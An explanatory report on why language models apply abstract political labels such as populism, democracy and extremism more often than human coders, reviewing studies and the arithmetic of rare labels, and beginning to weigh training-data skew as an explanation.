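# Why language models over-assign abstract political labels: training data and the rival explanations

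## The claim, and how over-assignment is measured

Large language models learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a question. Social scientists now use them for work that trained students used to do: reading speeches, news reports or posts and marking which ones have some political quality. Sometimes the quality is fairly concrete, such as a mention of taxes, but often it is one that scholars themselves dispute, such as populism, democracy, racism or extremism. In several studies, models applied such a label to a larger share of the texts than trained human coders did. This report calls that over-assignment, and it calls the human annotations against which researchers score a model the reference labels. A common explanation for over-assignment is skew in the web text from which models learn, but there are at least four rival explanations.

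In one example, human coders for the Global Populism Database, a collection of leaders' speeches, scored a campaign speech by Milo Đukanović, for decades the dominant politician in Montenegro. They gave it a 0 on a scale from 0 (little or no populism) through 1 (clear populism, but mild or inconsistent) to 2 (strong populism throughout). In *Populism Meets AI*, Jung, Chatterley and colleagues (2025) gave the same speech to OpenAI's GPT-5, with a prompt adapted from the coders' training materials and ten example speeches with their scores. With reasoning set to the minimum, the model's score averaged 0.58 over five runs. An analyst who counted scores of 0.5 or more as populist would have classified the speech as populist based on the model's score, but not the coders'.

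Over all twelve speeches in the test, GPT-5's mean score for populism was slightly below the coders' mean. The model compressed the scale, raising some low scores and lowering the high ones. For example, the coders gave a campaign speech by the Turkish president Recep Tayyip Erdoğan the full 2, while the model averaged 1.46. Yet with the 0.5 cut-off, five of the twelve speeches count as populist by the model's scores and four by the coders', so the model applied the label more often despite its lower average score. Twelve speeches are far too few to establish a rate, and the same model with its reasoning turned up gave the Đukanović speech only 0.16. Still, the example shows why the claim that "the model over-labels" needs to be made more precise before anyone tries to explain it.

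### How a model comes to give a label

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts each next word or word fragment in the pretraining corpus, a very large body of text mostly from the web. This produces a base model. If a base model is given a speech and asked whether the speech is populist, it may well continue with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses, so that it answers. Preference training then rewards the responses that people, or a second model used in their place, rate more highly. Each stage can change how probable the word "yes" is after a question about populism, and a political scientist's definition of populism rarely plays any part in the training.

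The prompt usually supplies that definition. In *Identifying Fine-grained Forms of Populism in Political Discourse*, Chalkidis, Brandl and Aslanidis (2026) asked models to classify single sentences from Donald Trump's 2016 campaign speeches. Their basic prompt told the model it was an assistant with expertise in identifying populism, defined populism in a few lines, and listed four lettered options: no populism, anti-elitism, people-centrism, or both. It then gave the sentence and asked which category was most relevant. This is called zero-shot labelling because the prompt contains instructions but no labelled examples. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software turns the result into one of the four letters. Some letters may be more likely than others regardless of the sentence. Researchers call this tendency a label prior, and it is one reason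 to vary the order of the options, as Chalkidis and colleagues did with the openly available models.

Other set-ups are simpler. In *Towards Coding Social Science Datasets with Language Models* (2023), both the human coders and GPT-3, an early model, marked short statements 1 if they contained populism and 0 if not. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2026) describe a fictional over-optimistic analyst who uses an even simpler prompt, "Classify as protest: yes/no". This prompt doesn't define protest, but the model still returns labels that look reasonable.

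### Codebooks

Human coders work from a codebook, the written definitions and rules for when to apply each label. Under the codebook for the Trump speeches, coders first read the whole speech and work out who "we" and "they" are. They then go sentence by sentence, skipping any that mention no social actors. For the rest, they decide whether the sentence invokes a moral and sovereign people, a corrupt elite, or both. The four students who did this work had practised on other speeches and received detailed feedback before they began. The model in the basic set-up got a short definition and one sentence out of context.

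A codebook discussed in *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) shows how much the practice matters. It covers how politicians claim credit for the outcomes of European summits. After several rounds of training, its original coders reached an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Independent coders who had only the published document reached about 0.43. Tai and Li suggest that some of the rules may have existed only in the original team's discussions. A zero-shot model is in the same position as the independent coders, or a worse one.

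Codebooks also differ on purpose. Halterman and Keith compare four that define "protest". One excludes any event where the participants are violent, while another counts riots. The correct label for "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" therefore depends on the codebook, and no codebook is more accurate than the rest. Political scientists, following Robert Adcock and David Collier, separate the background concept, the broad range of meanings a word has in ordinary use, from the narrower definition that a study writes down. Over-assignment is always relative to some narrower definition, so a model could apply the everyday sense of "protest" flawlessly and still over-assign the label under a strict codebook.

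### What makes a category contested

A committee could probably agree quickly on what counts as a "protest". But in 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts are "essentially contested", including art, democracy and social justice. People who argue over such a concept share a model case or two and agree that the term carries a value judgement. But the concept has several parts, and people can give decent reasons for weighing them differently, so more evidence doesn't end the dispute.

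Populism fits the description well enough. Jung and colleagues report that most scholars now accept a core idea, a moral struggle between a virtuous people and a corrupt elite. Beyond that core, Chalkidis and colleagues distinguish three schools, which treat populism as a leader's strategy for winning power, as a thin ideology, or as a way of talking. The student coders had particular difficulty with borderline cases involving attacks on the media and talk of corruption. Under the codebook, a sentence that attacks journalists counts as anti-elitist only if it frames them as part of an establishment set against the people. The category is abstract in the sense that coders can't determine this from the vocabulary alone and have to infer it from the speaker's framing.

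Small changes in definition have large effects on counts. Giovanni Sartori, writing about comparative politics in 1970, warned against conceptual stretching, which means applying a term to new cases by dropping parts of its meaning. A definition with fewer conditions covers more cases. Of the 15,025 sentences in the Trump data, about 1.5 percent contain both people-centrism and anti-elitism, which Chalkidis and colleagues require for full populism. About 7.4 percent contain at least one of the two. A coder who required only one would report nearly five times as much populism, even after reading every sentence correctly.

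### The arithmetic of a rare label

If the definition is settled and the reference labels are correct, three numbers determine what share of texts a model will label. Prevalence (π) is the share of texts to which the label applies. The true-positive rate (T) is the share of those texts that the model labels, and the false-positive rate (F) is the share of the remaining texts that it labels.

In a collection of N texts, πN deserve the label and the model catches TπN of them. The other (1−π)N do not deserve it, and the model labels F(1−π)N of those. Add the two and divide by N, and the labelled share q is

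q = πT + (1−π)F

If a category applies to 5 percent of texts, and a model correctly classifies 90 percent of the texts in the category and 90 percent of those outside it, then π = 0.05, T = 0.90 and F = 0.10. Among 1,000 texts, the model finds 45 of the 50 genuine cases and wrongly labels 95 of the other 950. That makes 140 labels, or q = 0.14. Although the model is 90 percent accurate, it applies the label to nearly three times the true share of texts, and roughly two in three of its labels are wrong.

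If half of 1,000 texts deserve the label, the same model correctly labels 450 of those 500 and wrongly labels 50 of the other 500. It therefore labels exactly 50 percent of the texts, which is the correct share. The model has the same error rates as before, but the 50 texts it wrongly labels now offset the 50 it misses.

| True share (π) | Labelled share (q) at T = 0.90, F = 0.10 | q divided by π |
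|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 10.8 |
| 5% | 14% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 26% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 74% | 0.9 |

The excess is zero when the number of wrong labels equals the number of missed cases, that is, when (1−π)F = π(1−T). For a rare category, this requires a very low rate of wrong labels. In the Trump data, where 7.4 percent of sentences are populist, a model that catches 90 percent of them would have to mislabel fewer than 1 percent of the neutral sentences just to get the total right. Rare categories are normal in this field. *Classifying populist language in American presidential and governor speeches* (2024) cites an estimate that at most 15 percent of party manifesto text is populist, and suggests that speeches probably contain no more than double that.

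Headline measures of quality hide much of this. Many studies report F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are correct) with recall (another name for T). F1 treats the two alike, so it doesn't show whether a model assigns a label too often or too rarely. In Tai and Li's test on reports of political violence in Pakistan, one model had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.46 for government attacks on civilians. If the two figures were swapped, F1 would stay at 0.60, but the model would go from labelling about half as many texts as it should to labelling nearly twice as many. The ratio of recall to precision equals q divided by π, so readers can calculate the size of an excess even when a paper doesn't report it. But the ratio describes the sample the researchers tested, and Tai and Li, like many others, drew theirs to balance the classes.

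Raw agreement can also mislead when a category is rare. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three human coders redo labelling tasks from fourteen political science studies. In four of them, fewer than 14 percent of the labels were positive. The coders agreed on more than 85 percent of the texts in each of those four, but their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was below 0.45. Similarly, the 90-percent-accurate model above has an alpha of about 0.42 against the reference labels when the category covers 5 percent of texts, and 0.80 when it covers half.

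An analyst who only wants the right total can correct it without understanding the errors. Halterman and Keith recommend having an expert label a random sample, averaging the difference between the model's labels and the expert's, and subtracting that average from the model's estimate. In the example, the average difference is 0.09, and subtracting it from 0.14 gives the true 0.05. The accuracy of the corrected total depends on the quality of the codebook behind the expert's labels.

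### Readiness to answer yes

We did not have to assume in this arithmetic that the model was biased towards the label. To test for that bias, we need to measure how readily the model assigns the label, independently of how common the category is. Psychologists use such a measure when they study detection, for example when a listener tries to hear a faint tone.

They picture each text as giving the coder some amount of evidence for the label. Texts that deserve the label give more on average than texts that don't, but the two groups overlap, and the standard version of the theory assumes two bell curves of equal width. The coder answers yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The distance between the curves measures how well the coder tells cases apart. The position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the curves, is the criterion:

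c = −½[z(T) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is about 1.28. A coder with a negative c accepts weak evidence and leans towards yes, while one with a positive c demands strong evidence and leans towards no.

For the model in the example, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28. These sum to zero, so c = 0, which means the model has no lean even though it reported nearly three times the true share.

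A model can even over-count a category while leaning towards no. If its ability to tell cases apart stays the same and its threshold moves to c = 0.5, a clear lean towards no, T falls to 0.78 and F to 0.04. At a prevalence of 5 percent, the model still labels about 7.5 percent of texts, one and a half times the true share. Bringing the count down to 5 percent would require a threshold of about 0.83, at which the model would miss a third of the genuine cases. Conversely, a model with c = −0.5, a clear lean towards yes, slightly under-counts a category that covers 90 percent of the texts.

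The phrase "models over-label" combines two claims. The first is that the count is too high, which depends on both the model and the collection of texts and can be established from q and π alone. The second is that the model answers yes too readily. Establishing this requires estimating T and F separately, with enough texts that fit the label and enough that don't. A random sample of 100 texts at 5 percent prevalence contains only about five genuine cases, far too few for a useful estimate of T.

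The criterion c depends on the unlabelled texts as well as the model. A set full of attacks on journalists will produce more false positives for populism than a set of weather reports, so F and c will change even if the model doesn't. A negative c can also arise in two ways. The model may accept weaker evidence across the board, or it may apply a broader concept, in which case it confidently labels one family of near-misses and leaves other texts unlabelled. Both can produce the same c, so distinguishing them requires checking which texts the model wrongly labels. All of these quantities also treat the reference labels as correct.

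The five explanations differ on where the extra labels come from. According to the first, skewed text in the pretraining corpus gives models too broad a sense of the contested words, or too strong an association between those words and politics. The second places the cause later, in instruction tuning and preference training, which may reward answers that lean towards applying a label. The third is that definitions don't match, because the model uses the background concept while the coders follow a codebook and habits from their own training. The fourth attributes most of the excess to the labelling set-up, including the wording of the prompt, the answer options and the rarity of the category. According to the fifth, some of the excess lies in the human labels, because coders miss cases or disagree about texts that the codebook does not settle.

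## How often models over-assign political labels, and when they do the opposite

One of the earliest careful reports of over-assignment comes from outside politics. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) uses 2,407 open-ended interviews from Cox's Bazar, a district of Bangladesh where many Rohingya refugees live in camps. In the interviews, refugees and local residents talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists read 789 of the transcripts and marked each question-and-answer pair with whatever codes applied. The comparison with the models covered 19 codes.

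Some codes cover concrete plans, such as wanting a child to become a doctor. Others cover what the sociologists called aspirations, which are either religious or secular. A parent who hopes a child will live with dignity has a secular aspiration, but no list of phrases could settle whether an answer counts as one. The religious code is easier to apply because its instructions include signs such as attending a madrasa, learning Arabic or becoming an Islamic scholar.

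Ashwin and colleagues tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) and two versions of Meta's Llama 2, a base model and one tuned for chat. Each prompt defined a single code, listed what to exclude, and gave four examples with the reasoning written out. The model also had to explain its reasoning before it answered. Despite this help, all three models over-assigned most of the codes. ChatGPT made the same decision as the sociologists 90.9 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent for each Llama model and 96.9 percent for small conventional classifiers trained on the sociologists' labels. Because many of the codes are rare, even ChatGPT's error rate of about 9 percent can produce more errors than there are genuine cases.

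The excess varied widely between codes. Secular aspirations appear about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' labels, but about 3 times as often in ChatGPT's, a ratio 2.5 times as high. Because ChatGPT over-assigned the religious code too, it must have applied the secular code more than 2.5 times as often as the sociologists did.

The errors also depended on who was speaking. In the sociologists' labels, refugees were more likely than local residents to voice low educational ambitions for a child, but this difference disappeared in ChatGPT's labels. Subtracting the average excess would therefore correct the total but not the comparison between groups.

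Ashwin and colleagues suggest that the models carry over preconceptions from their training data, though they did not test this. Of the two Llama models, the base model also over-assigned most codes, so chat tuning can't be the only source of the excess. But the study used models from 2023 and machine-translated text about family life, so the finding may not apply to newer models or to politics.

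### Populism, in opposite directions

Populism is the contested political category with the most direct tests, and their results conflict. Models clearly over-assign the label to sentences from Trump's 2016 speeches, but the main results are reported as F1 scores, so the excess has to be calculated.

Chalkidis and colleagues ran seven open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, plus OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all zero-shot. None did well, with F1 ranging from 0.32 to 0.51 for anti-elitism and from 0.20 to 0.34 for people-centrism. These scores could come from assigning the labels too often or too rarely. The score for the neutral class is more informative, because 92.6 percent of the sentences are neutral.

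GPT-4.1 must have called between 19 and 32 percent of sentences populist, which is 2.5 to 4.3 times the 7.4 percent in the reference labels. This follows from its F1 score of 0.85 for the neutral class. F1 for a class is twice the number of correct uses of the label, divided by the number of times the model used it plus the number of times it should have. If a model called 92.6 percent of sentences neutral, the correct share, at most 7.4 points of those labels could be wrong, so its F1 would be at least 0.92. Calling more sentences neutral couldn't lower that minimum. To score 0.85, GPT-4.1 must have called only 68 to 81 percent of sentences neutral.

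All nine models scored below 0.92, so they all over-assigned populism, provided that the fourteen test speeches are about as populist as the full set of seventy. Gemini (0.90) and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model (0.916) fell below 0.92 by a small margin, which a slightly more populist test set would erase. The other seven models scored well below 0.92.

Chalkidis and colleagues also let Gemini reason before answering, which made its labelling worse. It switched another 9 percent of all sentences to populist and 3 percent the other way. Careless student coders don't seem to explain the poor scores, since the average F1 of Gemini's best set-up only rose from 0.628 to 0.633 when the project's expert relabelled the test speeches. The sentences contain enough information to do better, since RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, reached 0.976 on the neutral class after training on the other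 56 speeches.

On whole speeches, models tended to err in the opposite direction, giving lower scores than human coders. Jung and colleagues had eight models score the twelve speeches by Erdoğan, Đukanović and the British prime minister David Cameron. They ran two of the models both with and without extended reasoning, for ten set-ups in total, and eight of these gave lower scores on average than the coders did. The average difference on the two-point scale ranged from 0.238 below the coders (Llama 4 Scout) to 0.075 above (OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B). The best set-ups still agreed very closely with the coders. On a concordance measure where 1 means identical scores, Qwen3 with reasoning reached 0.954 and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort reached 0.947, while Llama 4 Scout reached only 0.46.

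The GPT-5 set-up that counted five speeches as populist, against the coders' four, is the exception. With the same 0.5 cut-off applied to every score that Jung and colleagues publish, DeepSeek V3 finds four and the other eight set-ups find fewer. This under-count is fragile, because six of those eight miss only one speech, by Đukanović, which one human coder scored 0 and the other scored 1.

Jung and colleagues describe the models' compression of the scale as cautious scoring, but part of it may be an artefact. Any noisy grader would show some compression, because errors can only go up from a score of 0 and only down from a score of 2. Six of the twelve speeches have a human score of exactly 0.

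The nine models that read single sentences probably all label too many of them populist, GPT-4.1 by a factor of at least two and a half, while most of the set-ups that read whole speeches slightly underrate how populist the speeches are. The studies differ in the unit of text, the answer format, the models, and above all the instructions, which were a few lines in one case and about 65,000 tokens (word fragments) in the other, including ten graded speeches. They also take somewhat different theoretical approaches to populism. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Reasoning has no consistent effect, since it raised Gemini's count of populist sentences but lowered GPT-5's average score. Together, the results do rule out the simple explanation that the concept of populism is enough by itself to make models over-assign the label.

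### Models that err in opposite directions

When models rate democracy, the direction of error depends on the model. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, asked two models to do the work of the country experts at V-Dem, a project that rates every country's political institutions each year. In this task, unlike the others, neither the experts nor the models get a text to read, so they answer from what they know. One question asks whether the media are biased against opposition parties, with answers from 0 (the media cover only the official party) to 4 (they cover all newsworthy parties more or less impartially).

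The models answered 53 such questions about 171 countries for the year 2023, in the exact wording of V-Dem's codebook. V-Dem published its own ratings after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorised them. GPT-4o rated countries an average of 0.28 points lower than V-Dem's experts did, and was too low in about 80 percent of countries. Llama 3.1 70B rated them an average of 0.5 points higher, and was too high in 97 percent. A researcher who used these ratings to decide which countries count as democracies would tend to find too many with Llama and too few with GPT-4o.

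Both models matched V-Dem's experts almost perfectly on countries where the experts agreed with each other. As the experts' disagreement grew, GPT-4o's scores fell further below theirs and Llama's rose further above. Averaging the two models left a difference of only about 0.1, because their errors happened to have opposite signs, but Weidmann and colleagues point out that researchers usually don't know in advance which way a model leans.

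They also tested whether abstractness mattered in El Salvador and Niger, two countries where the models did badly. They compared four indicators that are easy to observe, such as whether the state bans parties, with four that are hard to observe, such as whether political power depends on wealth. The models' errors were as large on the easy indicators as on the hard ones. With only two countries and eight hand-picked indicators, this is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that models go wrong only where a concept has nothing concrete to observe.

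Models show a similar split when labeling extremism. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) tested three models on whether videos were conspiratorial or extremist, comparing their answers with labels that two people had settled after first disagreeing a good deal. GPT-4o-mini had a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.62, a pattern of over-labeling. Claude Sonnet 5 had a recall of 0.57 and a precision of 0.73, a pattern of under-labeling. Llama 3.3 was close to balanced.

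The number of texts labeled extremist depends on the definition as well as the model. *Beyond the pale* (2026) used language models to look for extremist texts in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. Under a definition from the extremism scholar J. M. Berger, Llama 3 picked out 1,356 texts and Qwen 2.5 only 373. Under a British definition, the counts were much closer, at 587 and 519. GPT-4o-mini confirmed 286 of Llama's 1,356 texts, but its labels aren't reference labels, so these counts don't show which model was right. A claim that models find a given percentage of a corpus extremist therefore means little without the name of the model and the text of the definition.

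### Election posts and other harmful content

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison on political text, used six models, two each from OpenAI, Google and Meta, to label 97,696 X posts about the 2024 US election for conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. The models applied "speculation" most often, to between 32.8 and 58.6 percent of posts depending on the model. The prompt defines speculation broadly, as circulating unverified claims for political advantage, driven by partisan interests and amplified in echo chambers, and a reader can rarely check any of that from the post alone.

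For comparison, 34 crowd workers labelled a random sample of 1,000 posts under the same definitions, with a majority vote among three workers deciding each label. When Wang and colleagues combined the votes of three models, the models caught 85 percent of the posts that the workers had called speculation. Yet Cohen's kappa, an agreement score that corrects for chance, was only about 0.31. Such a high catch rate with such poor agreement suggests that the models also labelled many posts that the workers didn't, and the two figures are enough to estimate how many. With T for the true-positive rate, κ for kappa, and π and q again for the shares that the reference and the model label, the definition of kappa rearranges to

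q/π = (2T − κ) / (κ + 2π(1 − κ))

If the combined models labelled between 33 and 59 percent of posts as "speculation", as the single models did, the workers applied the label to about 11 to 31 percent. The models would then have used it roughly two to three times as often as the workers. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.8 for hate speech (T = 0.64, κ = 0.43) and about 1.3 to 1.4 for conspiracy (T = 0.81, κ = 0.62). These estimates are rough because the inputs are averages over many combinations of models. The calculation leaves out sensationalism and satire because the kappas that Wang and colleagues give for them are identical for every single model, which looks like a copying error.

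The workers' labels are an unreliable standard. When two workers labelled the same posts for speculation, their agreement averaged a kappa of just 0.21, and their politics affected their answers. Centrists and independents used the speculation label most, while conservatives used it less and marked more posts as hate speech. A majority vote also discards any label that only one worker in three applied. When workers disagree about a fairly uncommon label, majority voting lowers the human count and makes the models' excess look bigger.

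*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of TikTok comments, has a better check on its human labels. Models marked comments as anti-immigrant more often than crowd workers did. An expert then labeled 120 of the comments separately, agreed with the crowd on 88.3 percent, and used the label slightly less often, so in this case the crowd had not simply missed anti-immigrant comments. Some of the models' extra labels were on short, ambiguous comments. The expert noted that it was unclear who these comments were about, or that one would have to see the video, but the models labeled them as if they were about immigrants.

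The clearest evidence of a surface cue affecting labels comes from toxicity, a concept close to incivility. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) examines online comments that people had labelled as not toxic and an older toxicity classifier had scored as clearly harmless. If such a comment contained three or more second-person words ("you", "your"), Anthropic's Haiku model was 3.8 to 12.7 times as likely to flag it, depending on the collection. When the researchers rewrote forum comments in the third person, Haiku's false-flag rate fell by 3.7 to 8.1 percentage points. In one set of dialogues, where most harmless turns address the other speaker anyway, a single "you" made no difference. Toxicity isn't a contested political concept in the way populism is, but the experiment changes one feature of the text and measures the effect on errors, which none of the populism studies does.

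### Whose labels the models exceed

How much models over-assign a label also depends on which people they are compared with. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five people labelled the same passages as the models, with the same detailed instructions, for moralizing, a way of arguing that is common in political text. Two student assistants with a few months on the project called 23 to 24 percent of the passages moralizing. Three more experienced members, including the project's leader, averaged 38 percent. The models labelled 59 percent, which is about 2.5 times the students' rate and just under 1.6 times the experienced members' rate.

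*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) goes further and suggests that the bias lies with the typical human coder, who assigns too few labels. It covers moral foundations, a psychological scheme that sorts moral language into kinds such as care, loyalty and sanctity. The study estimated the true labels statistically from many annotators instead of treating any one person as correct. Against those estimates, the models wrongly labelled 16.1 percent of the texts that lacked a foundation and missed 19.4 percent of those that had it. The average human wrongly labelled 10.1 percent and missed 52.7 percent.

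Putting these averages into the formula for the criterion gives about 0.06 for the models, which is almost no lean, and 0.67 for the humans, which is a heavy lean towards answering "no". Such a model will apply the label to more texts than the average annotator at any prevalence, and anyone who scores it against a single annotator will record over-assignment. This doesn't prove that the models are right, because the estimated truth comes from the same annotators.

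*The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), which used the same scheme, found that models missed far more, failing to detect between 58 and 90 percent of the texts that expressed loyalty or sanctity. Models can also under-use a very common label. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), human annotators labeled 67.5 percent of a set of tweets as against abortion, while three models gave that label to only 28 to 44 percent.

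There is less evidence for other political categories. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) finds that zero-shot models exaggerate the link between an article's tone towards a topic and the ideology they assign to the article, but it does not measure how often they over-assign labels. Published false-positive rates for nationalism are hard to find.

### Abstractness, rarity and harm as predictors

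The table collects the results for which at least a direction is known. Some of the sizes are the estimates worked out above.

| Construct | Study | Model | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular aspirations | Ashwin and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Over | More than 2.5 times |
| Populism, sentences | Chalkidis and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Over | 2.5 to 4.3 times |
| Populism, speeches | Jung and colleagues | Ten set-ups | Eight under, two over | −0.24 to +0.08 on a 0–2 scale |
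| Democracy | Weidmann and colleagues | GPT-4o | Under | −0.28 points |
| Democracy | Weidmann and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Over | +0.5 points |
| Speculation | Wang and colleagues | Votes of three models | Over | About 2 to 3 times |
| Hate speech | Wang and colleagues | Votes of three models | Over | About 1.8 times |
| Conspiracy | Wang and colleagues | Votes of three models | Over | About 1.3 to 1.4 times |
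| Conspiratorial or extremist video | *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* | GPT-4o-mini | Over | Recall 0.88, precision 0.62 |
| Conspiratorial or extremist video | *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* | Claude Sonnet 5 | Under | Recall 0.57, precision 0.73 |
| Moralizing | *The Moralization Corpus* | Several models | Over | 1.6 times experts, 2.5 times students |

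Models over-assign political labels more often than they under-assign them, but there are many exceptions. Three features of a category might predict how much models over-assign it: how rare it is, how abstract it is, and how harmful the thing it names is.

The evidence is mixed on whether models over-assign rare labels more than common ones. They should if the false-positive rate is fixed, because false positives then distort the results most when genuine cases are few, and the Trump sentences fit that expectation. But false-positive rates vary across categories, and comparisons within a single study give the idea less support. The sociologists in Cox's Bazar used the secular code more often than the religious one, and ChatGPT inflated the secular code more. On the election posts, the models' most common label, speculation, has the largest of the three estimated excesses, although hate speech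 is rarer than conspiracy and has a larger excess.

Models label some rare categories well. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) tested models on seven frames (the angles from which a story presents an issue) in news coverage. Claude reached a kappa of 0.95 on a frame present in 12 percent of the texts, so it can have applied that frame to at most about 13 percent of them. Its kappa was lower, at 0.47, on a frame present in 38 percent.

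The harmfulness of a label doesn't explain over-assignment any better. Models over-flag toxic and anti-immigrant comments, but ChatGPT also over-assigned the hope that one's child will live with dignity, and Llama 3.1 over-assigned democracy, which are both positive labels. Among the election labels, hate speech is probably the most harmful, yet its estimated excess is smaller than that of speculation.

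Of the three, abstractness fits the evidence best. It fits the contrast between secular and religious aspirations, and it fits speculation and moralizing, where the coder has to infer a motive or purpose that the text may not state. If disagreement among people is a fair measure of how abstract a category is, it also fits the election posts. The workers agreed least on speculation, more on hate speech and most on conspiracy, and the models over-assigned speculation most, hate speech less and conspiracy least. The democracy ratings fit too, since the models were furthest off on the countries that the experts disagreed about.

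But when human annotators disagree, taking the majority vote can by itself inflate an excess, so part of this pattern may come from the reference labels. El Salvador and Niger don't fit the pattern, and neither do loyalty and sanctity, which models mostly missed even though they are as abstract as anything in the table. Abstractness seems to predict how far a model will stray from the human labels, but it is a weak guide to whether the model will over-assign or under-assign them.

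Even that rests on one pair of interview codes, three labels for election posts and one country-rating exercise. Only the two populism studies test models on a contested political concept in political text and use trained coders' labels as the reference. Models over-assigned the label in one study and under-assigned it in the other.

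## First explanation: the text that models learn from is skewed

Suppose a politician from a nationalist party gives a speech that calls for lower immigration but never sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. Under the codebooks described so far, the speech isn't populist. If a model labels it populist anyway, the pretraining corpus is the obvious place to look for the cause, because most of what the model learned about politics came from it. Ashwin and colleagues suspected learned preconceptions in the Cox's Bazar interviews for the same reason. But a corpus can be skewed in at least four ways, and each produces the wrong label differently.

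The word "populist" may be so common in the training text that the model is likely to produce it whatever the speech contains. Journalists may use the word so loosely that the model has learned a concept broad enough to cover the speech. "Populist" may appear so often near the party's name, or near the topic of immigration, that either is enough for the model to apply the label. Or the training text may include more writing by the party's opponents than by its supporters, and the model may have learned to describe the party as its opponents do.

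| Source of skew | Labels the model over-assigns | Texts that get the extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Labels with common names, when the model has to write the name | All texts alike |
| Loose usage | Labels that journalists stretch | Texts that fit the everyday sense but not the codebook |
| Co-occurrence | Labels tied to a party, topic or tone | Texts that carry the cue, while texts with the opposite cue get too few |
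| Political lean | Labels that one side uses to criticise the other | Texts from the side with less of its own writing in the corpus |

### Common words as likely answers

Some set-ups make the model write out the name of a category. The software then compares the probabilities of the candidate words. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, give the probability of label k as

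P(label k) = P(word k | prompt) / Σ P(word i | prompt)

where the prompt includes the text to be labelled and the sum runs over all the label words. A common word tends to start with a lead, because the model gives it a fairly high probability after almost any prompt. If the lead is two to one, the text has to favour the rival label by more than two to one before the answer changes. The model may tell cases apart as well as ever, but its criterion has moved.

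In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) directly tested whether word frequency affects the choice of label. They had GPT-3 sort encyclopedia entries into fourteen topics, with equal numbers of entries in each. GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist". Across the topics, how often it chose a label correlated at 0.67 with how common the label's name is in Google's word counts. With only fourteen labels, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, so frequency probably matters, but how much is uncertain. These topics are also almost entirely uncontested.

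Instruction tuning doesn't remove the problem. Liusie and colleagues gave FlanT5, an instruction-tuned model, pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The model often gave higher probabilities to the words for "follows" and "contradicts", so it chose the neutral answer too rarely. This resembles over-assignment, because the neutral answer corresponds to "no populism" in a political codebook. On one set of sentence pairs, accuracy averaged 45 percent across prompts and label words, and rose to 78.5 percent after the researchers evened out the labels' starting probabilities.

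Two papers offer clues about how a word's frequency in the training text affects a model. *LLM Biases* (2026) derives that, early in training, a model's representation of a word develops at a speed proportional to the word's share of the corpus. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) finds that the tokens models predict in an unusually large number of contexts are mostly the corpus's frequent tokens, and that this link grows stronger as training goes on.

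Frequency may also affect how a model judges the text it is given. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) finds that models are better at judging whether one sentence follows from another when word frequencies happen to point to the right answer. Models fine-tuned on such tasks depend on frequency even more.

Reward models, which score answers during preference training, show a trace of the same effect. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), all ten reward models scored common words higher when the prompt asked about the "best" thing, though this could be because positive words are common. With the words' sentiment held constant, only two of the ten still favoured common words for "best", but eight did for "worst". The paper suggests that the effect of word frequency may carry over from pretraining into reward models,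 even though they are supposed to measure something else.

Word frequency therefore influences labels, but it is a poor explanation for the cases that matter most here. When GPT-4.1 labelled Trump's sentences, it answered with a letter, so it never had to write "populism". In the Cox's Bazar study, each prompt asked about a single code, so the names of the codes never competed with each other. In set-ups like these, only the frequencies of non-political answers ("yes", "no", "A" and "B") could directly affect the label.

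### How loosely journalists use the labels

Political scientists criticized the press's use of "populism" well before anyone used a language model to code speeches. In *Thrown around with abandon?*, Bale, van Kessel and Taggart (2011) compared how British newspapers and scholars used the word. Kranert's *When populists call populists populists* says the newspaper articles they studied came from broadsheets and covered six months of 2007 and 2008. Journalists applied the word to seemingly unrelated people around the world, often as a criticism, and the policies they associated with it followed no clear logic.

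*Populism, the media, and the mainstreaming of the far right* (Brown and Mondon, 2021) examined a year of the Guardian's coverage, beginning in November 2018, when the newspaper launched a series on populism. It found 3,996 uses of "populism", "populist" and related forms in 1,548 articles. About two-thirds of those articles used such a word only once, often without explaining it. Writers applied the term to football, theatre, art, worries about exhaust fumes and the film *Sweet Home Alabama*, and one called a musician "a fervent jazz populist".

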